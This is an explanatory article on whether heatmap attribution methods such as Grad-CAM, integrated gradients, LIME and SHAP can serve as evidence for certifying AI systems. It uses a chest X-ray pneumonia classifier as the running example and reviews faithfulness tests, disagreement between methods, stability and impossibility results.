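# Heatmaps and similar explanations as evidence for certifying AI, and what users infer from them

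## What a heatmap shows, how it is computed and what a certificate claims

A heatmap, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay on an input to an AI model, most often a photograph or a medical scan. The colour of each part shows a computed score for how much that part contributed to the model's output. The algorithm that computes the scores is called an attribution method. Heatmaps spread along with neural networks, which classify images well but have no written rules for a reviewer to read, because their behaviour depends on millions of numbers fitted to data. Heatmaps are post-hoc explanations, meaning that software computes them after training, for a model that was not designed to be readable. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, count attribution methods among the earliest and most common in explainable AI (XAI),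 the field that tries to make model decisions understandable to people.

A manufacturer may offer heatmaps to an assessor as a sign that a system is sound. A rule may require the manufacturer to build some explanation into the product, and a doctor may glance at a heatmap before deciding whether to follow the AI. All of these uses rely on assumptions about what the colours mean, and that meaning depends on how the software computes them.

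Chest X-rays make a good case to think with. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a network of 121 layers that takes a frontal chest X-ray, shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, and returns a probability of pneumonia together with a heatmap. Their training data came from a public set of 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, with labels that a program had extracted from radiology reports. On 420 test images the network reached an F1 score of 0.435, against an average of 0.387 for four radiologists. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged images that are right, and recall, the share of true cases found. The team scored each reader, human or machine, against the labels of the other four.)

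Suppose hospitals can buy a system developed from that one. A radiologist opens an X-ray, and the screen shows a pneumonia score of 0.91 and a red patch over the lower left lung.

### What a certificate claims

Before such software reaches a ward, a hospital or a regulator may want a certificate for it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of two international standards bodies, defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that a product, process or other object fulfils specified requirements, meaning stated needs or expectations. In certification, a third party that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product issues the statement of conformity. If the maker issues it, it is called a declaration. ISO's plain-language guide, also titled *Conformity assessment*, describes a certificate as written assurance from an independent body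 and adds that ISO itself does not provide such assurance. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) starts from nearly the same definition.

A certificate therefore covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down, for the range of objects that ISO/IEC calls the scope of attestation. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, this assurance is not in itself a legal guarantee. The certificate should also state the conditions of use. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) summarises the European aviation rules as requiring a system to perform its intended function safely under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. A certificate for the pneumonia classifier might state (the figures are invented) that the software flags at least 90% of pneumonia cases and raises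 false alarms on at most 15% of healthy patients, when used on frontal X-rays of adults taken in emergency departments on listed machines. It would not cover children. It also would not establish whether the network relies on the same signs as a radiologist, unless someone had made that a requirement.

Explanations matter to certification because an older way of showing conformity does not work for learned software. Tambon and colleagues explain that programmers used to write a system's rules, whereas training induces them from examples, so a specification must now cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. Vidot and colleagues point out that engineers have had to trace each line of aircraft software back to a requirement, which nobody can do with a trained network's weights. Engineers also cannot fully specify in words what a runway looks like in every weather and light,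 so they collect many pictures of runways instead. An explanation of the trained model might restore some of the lost confidence.

It is less clear how an assessor would use a heatmap. ISO/IEC distinguishes testing, which determines a characteristic of the object according to a procedure, from inspection, which may rely on professional judgement where the requirements are general. The 90% in the invented certificate would be checked by testing. Manufacturers usually present a heatmap as a qualitative explanation that a person judges by looking, with no pass mark. It therefore fits more easily under inspection, where its worth depends on the inspector's judgement and on what the colours mean.

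### Three roles for an explanation

People who say that explanations will help make AI certifiable may mean different things. One is that explanations can serve as evidence for the assessor. For example, the manufacturer of the pneumonia classifier submits heatmaps to support the claim that the network relies on the lungs and ignores spurious cues. These are features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but are not a reason for it, such as a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. To support the claim, the heatmaps must reflect the network's actual computation, and the X-rays used to make them must represent the whole domain of use.

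An explanation can also be a required feature of the product, like a warning light in a car. The assessor then checks that the explanation is there and has the properties required by the law or scheme. If the only requirement is that the screen display an explanation, a heatmap can meet that requirement even if it is worthless as evidence about the network.

A heatmap can also be offered as a safeguard for the user at the moment of decision. A radiologist, for example, compares the red patch with the film and then follows or overrules the model's score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) suggested in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that showing a doctor the part of an image behind a recommendation could help the doctor understand the model's strengths and weaknesses and compensate for them. Only a study of doctors can establish whether it does, because even a perfectly faithful map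 would fail as a safeguard if they drew the wrong conclusions from it.

Vidot and colleagues similarly distinguish explanations by audience. In aeronautics, they expect the designer, the authorities, the pilot and the accident investigator each to need a different explanation. The designer's use, debugging, is the least demanding, because a developer who uses a heatmap to find one real fault has benefited even if other heatmaps were no help. Fresz and colleagues distinguish this auxiliary use from the more consequential one of providing assurances about how a model functions.

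The distinction between local and global explanations also matters for all three roles. A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation covers how the model behaves in general. Heatmaps are local, so a red patch on one patient's X-ray concerns only that X-ray. The certificate makes a claim about every X-ray in its scope, so anyone who argues from heatmaps to a certificate has to say how a collection of single cases supports the general claim.

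The other distinction is between faithfulness, how far an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility, how far it looks right to a person. A case from *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020), a project in which a radiologist reviewed the model's output, shows how easily the two are confused. On one X-ray the network correctly reported both pneumonia and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The colours for pneumonia lay over the diseased area, but those for effusion lay somewhere unexpected. The radiologist could see that the effusion map was implausible, but could not tell from the picture whether the network had reached a correct answer from the wrong part of the film or the attribution method had put the colours in the wrong place. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the same difficulty in separating a model's errors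 from those of an attribution method. The difficulty also applies to the pneumonia map, although a reader is less likely to question a map that looks right.

### From the network to a score for each pixel

A trained network gives an X-ray $x$, with pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a pneumonia score $F(x)$. An attribution method takes the image, the network and a chosen output (here "pneumonia"), and returns a number $a_i$ for each pixel or region. The methods fall roughly into those that work backwards through the network and those that alter the image and measure how the score changes.

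The simplest of the backward methods is the plain gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013):

$$a_i = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the rate at which the score would change if pixel $i$ alone became slightly brighter. Maps usually plot its absolute value, so they mark the pixels that *Saliency-driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes as needing the least modification to affect the class score the most. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the network as "looking at" such a pixel. Its quotation marks are needed because a derivative measures how a small change would affect the score, but doesn't show what produced the current score.

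Raw gradient maps are also hard to read. *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning* (2021) attributes their speckle to the loss of class-related signal as it passes back through a deep network. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients to smooth the map. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) found that a refined gradient method produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph containing both. On an X-ray with two diseases, a method with that defect could hardly show which opacity went with which diagnosis.

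Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This extends the linear formula, in which coefficient times value is exactly what a feature adds to the total. For a network it is an approximation, which *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. A pixel with the value zero therefore scores zero, however steep the gradient. Preprocessing determines which pixels have that value. Zero is black in a raw image, but it becomes a shade of grey when, like Rajpurkar and colleagues and many others, one first shifts and rescales the pixel values by the average and spread of a large photo collection.

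Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, makes the comparison point explicit. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and the method adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual image:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

With a black baseline, one can imagine the X-ray fading in from darkness while the software records, at each step, how strongly the score responds to each pixel. In practice a sum over 20 to 300 steps comes within 5% of the integral. The scores then satisfy what the paper terms completeness:

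$$\sum_{i=1}^n a_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

The attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, so each is a share of a known total, and a user can check the sum.

Integrated gradients was designed to fix a defect of the plain gradient. Take a model with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though the output is 1 there and 0 at the baseline $x = 0$. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that if an input and baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature should get a non-zero score. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom, which they call sensitivity, and a second one, implementation invariance, which requires that two networks get the same scores if they give the same outputs on all inputs, even if they are built differently.

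The method's drawback is that it requires a baseline, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) lists the choice of baseline as an open research question. A black image is the usual choice for photographs, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of pure noise conveys absence just as well. On an X-ray, the choice can affect which signs of disease the heatmap shows, because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ gives any pixel that equals its baseline value a score of exactly zero. Air appears dark on a chest film and pneumonia appears as a pale opacity, so a black baseline suits pneumonia tolerably well. For a collapsed lung, where the sign is dark air in the wrong place, a black baseline would suppress the pixels of interest.

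Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image, layer after layer, and each filter in a layer yields a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps $A^k$ of one layer, normally the last convolutional one, and computes a weight for each from the gradient of the class score $y^c$, averaged over the $Z$ positions in the grid:

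$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so regions that lowered the pneumonia score, for example a stretch of clear lung, don't appear on the map. Selvaraju and colleagues choose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between class-related meaning and position, since later layers discard position. The map has the same grid size as that layer, which was 14 × 14 in the networks they used. When the map is stretched over an X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels.

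The CheXNet heatmap comes from Grad-CAM's predecessor, class activation mapping, which fits only networks that average each feature map and feed the averages straight into the final layer. Rajpurkar and colleagues compute

$$M_c = \sum_k w_{c,k} f_k$$

where $f_k$ is the $k$th feature map and $w_{c,k}$ its weight in the final layer for disease $c$. In such a network the map has an exact meaning: Selvaraju and colleagues show that the class score, before the last function squeezes it into a probability, is the average of the map's cells (apart from any constant term). Each cell is a share of the score. Even so, a cell's value depends on more of the film than the block beneath it, because every earlier layer has mixed neighbouring pixels together.

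Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back through the network. Each neuron divides the share it receives among the neurons that fed it, according to fixed rules, until the shares reach the pixels. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, report that the original LRP rules, without later adjustments for numerical stability, give the same result as gradient times input up to a scaling factor. Their own method, DeepLIFT, also works backwards, but passes back only the difference between each neuron's activation and its activation on a reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two networks that produce identical outputs on every input but get different LRP and DeepLIFT scores, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution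 Method* (2023) repeats the finding. For LRP, this seems to conflict with the equivalence to gradient times input, which gives the same scores for both networks, and the details of the rules presumably explain the discrepancy. Part of an LRP or DeepLIFT map may therefore reflect how engineers built a network rather than anything the network does.

### Altering the image and watching the score

Occlusion needs no access to the network's internal workings. The software covers one patch of the X-ray at a time, runs the network again and records how far the pneumonia score drops. With non-overlapping patches of 16 × 16 pixels, that takes 196 runs for one image of 224 × 224. Selvaraju and colleagues found their Grad-CAM maps very similar to occlusion maps on an example image, with a fraction of the computation. A chest film with a grey square on it resembles nothing in the training data, and the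 score may drop for that reason alone, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out about altered images generally.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the image, usually by switching whole regions on and off. It then fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum of the regions present, to the network's scores on those copies. The heatmap's colours show the simple model's weights. These weights describe the network only as well as the simple model fits it, and only for images similar to those copies.

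SHAP borrows from the theory of cooperative games, where the Shapley value divides a joint gain among the players. Start with every feature at its baseline value and put in the actual values one at a time. The Shapley value of a feature is the change in the score when its turn comes, averaged over all possible orders:

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \Big[ F(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - F(x_S) \Big]$$

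Here $N$ is the set of all features and $x_S$ is the input with the features in $S$ at their actual values and the rest at baseline. When the features are pixels, there are too many orders to evaluate them all. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels and therefore 10,000! orders, and that evaluating a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Practical versions work with larger regions, sample some of the orders or use a shortcut. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) treats DeepLIFT as one such approximation.

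### One score, two sets of attributions

A very small model shows how far apart these methods can land without any of them being at fault. Shrikumar and colleagues use it to illustrate saturation, the state in which a score has reached its ceiling and more evidence adds nothing. The score is

$$s = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

and the input is $x = (1, 1)$. One of the patients whose films Rajpurkar and colleagues reproduce had pneumonia in the left lower and the right upper lobe, so let $x_1$ stand for disease in the one and $x_2$ for disease in the other. Either is enough for the maximum score of 1.

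At $(1, 1)$ the sum is 2, which is above the ceiling of 1. A slight change in either feature leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are 0, and so is gradient times input. Removing one feature still gives $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, so occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, also returns 0 for each.

For integrated gradients with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the score is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The gradient for each feature is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$, and after that it is 0. Each feature therefore gets 0.5, and the two sum to 1, the difference in score between input and baseline. The Shapley calculation averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. In either order, the first feature raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each feature again gets 0.5.

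| Method | Question to which the number is the right answer | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the score change if this feature changes slightly? | 0 | 0 |
| One-at-a-time removal | How far does the score fall if this feature alone goes? | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | What share of the rise does this feature get if both grow together from zero? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
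| Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | What does this feature add on average, over all orders of arrival? | 0.5 | 0.5 |

LIME could give the two features zero or nonzero scores, depending on its settings. If its altered copies stay close to $(1, 1)$, the model's output doesn't change and LIME returns 0 for each feature. If it switches the features fully on and off and gives the four combinations equal weight, the best-fitting weighted sum has a coefficient of 0.5 for each.

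For this patient, clearing both lobes would lower the score to 0, but clearing only one would leave it at 1, because disease in either lobe is enough. A radiologist who saw a blank gradient map might wrongly conclude that neither lobe mattered. If a map showed both lobes in the same medium colour, the radiologist might wrongly expect that clearing one would halve the score.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree in this example only because of the particular function. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients assigns the entire change to $x_1$, the feature that limits the score, while the Shapley method splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, write that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. The methods also disagree on real networks, where nobody can work out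 the right answer by hand.

These numbers also do not describe how features combine. The score in the example works like an "or", but no pair of attributions shows this. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that their own and related work leaves out the interactions between input features and the logic the network uses. Fresz and colleagues add that a highlighted area does not reveal whether the form or the texture of the object mattered. A red patch over the lower left lung may mark a response to the shape of an opacity, to its texture, or to an electrode lying over it.

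### From scores to colours

The attribution method produces a grid of numbers, and turning it into the picture on the radiologist's screen involves several more choices. The software may first add up the scores of the colour channels, and it either keeps or drops the signs. It stretches a coarse grid to the size of the image, often by interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres with intermediate values. The soft contours of a Grad-CAM blob come from this step and contain no information about position finer than one cell. The software may also remove everything below a threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues kept only values above 15% of the map's maximum to draw boxes around objects. The software then converts the numbers to colours and blends the result with the image.

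Conventions for drawing heatmaps differ even within a single paper. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues scale the brightness of the original pixels by their attributions. For retinal scans, they overlay positive attributions in green and negative ones in red on a grey image. Selvaraju and colleagues use red for regions that support the class in their Grad-CAM pictures, but blue for evidence in the occlusion maps of the same figure. Red can therefore mark evidence for a class, evidence against it, or neither, depending on the picture.

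Scaling is the step with the largest consequences. Plotting software commonly stretches each map over the full range of colours, in effect dividing its scores by the map's own maximum. The highest-scoring cell therefore always appears in the strongest colour, however small its score. In a network like CheXNet, the average of the cells is a score $z$, which the final function $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns into a probability. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the map has only four cells, there is no constant term, and the software sets negative cells to zero before scaling, as Grad-CAM does.

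| X-ray | Cells of the map | Average | Probability of pneumonia | Cells after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4, 2, 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| B | 0.08, 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| C | 0.5, −9, −8, −3.5 | −5 | 0.007 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

X-rays A and B get identical heatmaps, though the evidence in A is a hundred times as strong as in B and the network is close to undecided about B. X-ray C's heatmap has a single spot in full red, though the network scored the X-ray as almost certainly free of pneumonia. A threshold at 15% of each heatmap's maximum would change none of the three, because it scales with the heatmap's values.

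The raw scores contain the information that is lost in the display step. Because integrated gradients add up to a known total, Sundararajan and colleagues could report for one molecule in a chemistry model that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. A display can preserve such amounts if it uses one scale for all images, although X-ray B would then look nearly blank beside X-ray A. To compare heatmaps across patients, an assessor needs a common scale, the raw scores, or at least the maximum by which the software divided each map.

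## Whether a heatmap reflects what the model computes

Researchers can't check a heatmap against a known correct answer, because if they knew which pixels had produced the pneumonia score of 0.91, they wouldn't need an attribution method. They therefore test faithfulness indirectly, either by changing the network and checking whether the map changes too, or by changing the pixels the map marks and checking whether the score changes. Both approaches assume something about how a faithful map would behave, and most of the disputes are about those assumptions.

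### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a heatmap that doesn't depend on the weights can't show any of it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to design two tests. In the first, they reset a trained network's weights to random values, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the new maps with the original map of the same image. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained another network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the true labels, the heatmap method can't be explaining how images relate to labels.

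The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the team randomised the network. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was randomised. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero as they travel back through the network's ReLU units, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that result by a Grad-CAM map to get finer detail. The maps from both methods also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. On a chest film, the two methods would presumably trace the ribs and the border of the heart for any network, trained or not.

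For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. In maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, because both methods multiply by pixel values. With signs kept, the rank correlation between old and new maps (1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders) fell to zero when only the top layers were random. With signs dropped, as display software often drops them, much of the similarity remained. A radiologist looking at an unsigned map might not notice that half the network was random.

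In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that a method can fail this test without being faulty, because many test images contain one centred object and little else. In the extreme case of a handwritten digit on a blank background, a random network may also respond to the digit because nothing else is there, so its map matches the trained network's. They therefore built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation marked both halves for the untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed. They concluded that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

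Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the scoring as well. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so the factor is close to zero too, and the test counts low similarity as success. An algorithm that ignored the network and coloured pixels at random would therefore get an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy to begin with, which may account for part of their good showing.

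Their other objection is that randomising only the top layers leaves the lower layers working as before. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of the image, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave that part blank both before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, a network with connections that bypass layers, the class scores stayed correlated after the team randomised a layer, and a faithful map should reflect that. Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test on the same methods, in which Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which do poorly under randomisation, clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

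*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) still uses the test. It resets ten randomly chosen layers and scores a method by one minus the absolute correlation between the maps from before and after, so a method that produced random noise would also score well. For the pneumonia classifier, the most informative version would randomise every layer and use real chest X-rays. Binder and colleagues' point about intact lower layers would then mostly no longer apply, and a method whose map did not change would be hard to defend. A changed map would show only that the method depends on the network in some way.

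### Deleting the pixels that the map marks

Deletion tests directly measure how removing parts of an image affects the network's confidence. The software removes patches in order from the highest heatmap value to the lowest and records the confidence after each step. If the heatmap ranks the most important patches highest, confidence should drop early, so the area under the confidence curve should be small. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a large area is better. For both tests, evaluators compare the result with one from a random order.

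These tests share the weakness of occlusion. The missing patches have to be filled with something, usually a flat colour, and the model's confidence may collapse because the image looks strange, whichever patches are missing. On a chest film, black means air, so blacking out an opacity may produce something that looks like a different disease.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how much the choice of filling matters. The researchers trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and tested its heatmaps on 116 scans. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on the others (its "attention"). The researchers could therefore compare three kinds of flat fill with a fourth option, leaving a patch out of the attention computation so that no artificial colour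 enters the network. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random order and for three attribution methods. HiResCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of all layers with gradients.

| What replaces a deleted patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
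| Darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Nothing (patch left out of attention) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method does meaningfully better than chance, and HiResCAM does slightly worse. All the values in that row are close to one third, the average a three-class network would reach if the black patches left it unable to tell the classes apart. When the software leaves patches out of the attention computation, all three methods do much better than the random order. An assessor would conclude that the heatmaps were worthless if given only the first row, and fairly good if given only the last. Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of methods changes with the filling. This finding is weaker for the top two methods, because the differences between them are well inside the confidence intervals.

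The network was also right on only 57% of the scans. That doesn't invalidate the test, since a map can be faithful to a poor model, but the ranking might differ for a better model.

Even with a good filling, the test doesn't single out one correct map. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout got the same deletion score in the last row, yet their maps of scans without lesions differed noticeably. A good score means that the marked patches jointly matter to the output, but it doesn't show why they matter or whether the colours between the strongest and the weakest are proportional to the patches' importance.

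Retraining avoids the strange images. Hooker and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked pixels from the training data and trained a new network on the altered images. Poolpol and colleagues report that several attribution methods performed about as well as random rankings in that test. But the retrained network is not the one the manufacturer wants to sell, and it may have learned to use whatever information remained.

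### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

Because these tests are so uncertain, a developer might compute several heatmaps and trust what they have in common. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly took disagreement to mean a different set of top features, a different order or a different sign. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's Shapley values measure different things.

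The team then measured disagreement among six methods. One measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top eleven words at the same rank. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods worked with regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, both used regions and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which used single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

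That last number is weaker evidence against the methods than it looks, because methods that measure different things can disagree without either being wrong, as in the two-lobe example, and the order of tens of thousands of single pixels may be mostly noise. Consistent with this, Krishna and colleagues found that on records of criminal defendants, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed. Conflicting explanations are still a practical problem. When the team showed pairs of them to another group of researchers and engineers, 86% of the answers were either an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or an admission that the person didn't know how to choose.

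A manufacturer seeking certification therefore has a good chance of finding a heatmap that looks right if it can choose the method after seeing the maps. Requiring agreement among methods wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control during training. Training for agreement may be useful for other reasons, but the resulting agreement isn't independent confirmation. A manufacturer can also produce reassuring explanations for a model that does not merit them.

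### Small changes in the image and certified stability

Several teams have found that imperceptible changes to an image can produce a very different heatmap without changing the prediction. Two X-rays of the same patient, taken a minute apart, may therefore get different heatmaps, even though the heatmaps should presumably be about the same.

The two-lobe score from the previous section, $s = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, shows how this can happen. At $(0.50, 0.49)$ the score is 0.99 and both gradients are 1. At $(0.50, 0.51)$ the score is 1 and both gradients are 0. The score changes by 0.01, while the gradient map goes from full strength to blank. Both maps show the gradient correctly, so an unstable map can be faithful, though it is of little use to a radiologist who reads it as a description of the patient.

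Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work out the general relation for a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(\langle w, x \rangle)$, where $w$ are the weights and $H$ is a smooth function applied to the weighted sum. If $a(x)$ is the gradient map, then for a slightly altered image $x'$

$$\|a(x') - a(x)\| \le \Big(\sup_z |H''(z)|\Big)\, \|w\|^2 \, \|x' - x\|$$

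The second derivative $H''$ measures how sharply the function bends. The sharper the bend and the larger the weights, the more the map can change for a given change in the image. The corner in the two-lobe score is the limiting case, where the change has no finite bound. This suggests making the network smoother. Bhusal and colleagues tried adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to mislead it. The maps became sparser and steadier under random noise, but they got worse by another measure. On small pictures of clothing, the change in the gradient map relative to the change in the network's outputs rose from 11.03 to 13.12. Adding a smoothing layer lowered it to 11.77.

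Adversarial training made the maps tidier, but it lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 89.9% to 79.9%, and on a set of larger photographs from 96.3% to 70.8%. Hospitals would hardly accept such a loss of accuracy in a pneumonia classifier.

A different response is to prove that a map is stable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, call the result a certified explanation. The word has nothing to do with a third party's certificate here and refers to a mathematical guarantee. Their procedure makes 100 copies of an image, adds random noise to each and computes a heatmap for every copy. It reduces each heatmap to two values, 1 for pixels in the top $K$% and 0 for the rest. If a statistical test on the copies supports the claim that a pixel gets the same value more than 75% of the time under such noise, the procedure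 certifies that value, and otherwise it abstains. For the certified pixels, the value in the combined map provably stays the same under any change to the image up to the radius

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\tau$ the required share and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With the paper's settings, $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, $R$ is about 0.10, and the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

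This radius is small. It limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1 in the usual 256 levels, raising every value by one level gives a change of length 1.5, about fifteen times the radius. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed two-valued map, not the ordinary heatmap on the radiologist's screen.

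More importantly, a map can be stable and still be wrong. If a program painted the same square on every X-ray, every pixel of its map would be certified. Anani and colleagues found that the gradient and Guided Backpropagation, when applied to the last layer of a ResNet-18, were among the most stable of the twelve methods because they produced nearly the same grid pattern each time. To test whether the maps highlighted the right thing, the team arranged four photographs in a square and measured how much of the map fell on the photograph of the class in question, and these two methods did no better than chance.

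The same maps did well in the team's deletion test, which set the marked pixels to zero. Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting a grid of pixels disrupts the network even when those pixels aren't relevant, a familiar weakness of such tests. LRP and RISE, which averages the network's scores over many randomly masked copies of the image, had the best balance of stability, localisation and faithfulness. Those results came from 100 photographs that two of the networks had classified with high confidence, a much easier case than an uncertain chest X-ray.

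### What a sum of attributions cannot settle

Integrated gradients and SHAP have a stronger theoretical basis than most methods, and their scores add up to a known total. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this property doesn't help answer the questions people usually have, such as whether the network's score would change if a feature were slightly different. They call this counterfactual model behaviour.

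A case with one feature shows the core of the argument. Let $t$ be the brightness of a patch of lung, on a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the value in the patient's film. Here are three possible models, with the raw score as a function of $t$:

| Model | Attribution to the patch at $t = 1$ | Effect of making the patch slightly brighter |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 1 | Score rises |
| $\min(1, 2t)$ | 1 | Score stays the same |
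| $\min(2t, 2 - t)$ | 1 | Score falls |

All three models give 0 at the baseline and 1 on the film. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to that difference, and the patch is the only feature, so it gets 1 in all three cases. No one could tell from the heatmap which model produced it. The theorem extends this to many features by also requiring linearity, which means that if a model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature must get the attribution it would get on its own.

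The formal result treats reading a heatmap as a statistical test between two hypotheses, for instance that the score doesn't react to the patch and that it does. Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a reaction that exists, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of reporting no reaction when there is none. A person who ignores the map and answers "it reacts" with probability $c$ has sensitivity $c$ and specificity $1 - c$, which sum to 1. According to the theorem, no rule that uses only complete and linear attributions can guarantee a higher sum.

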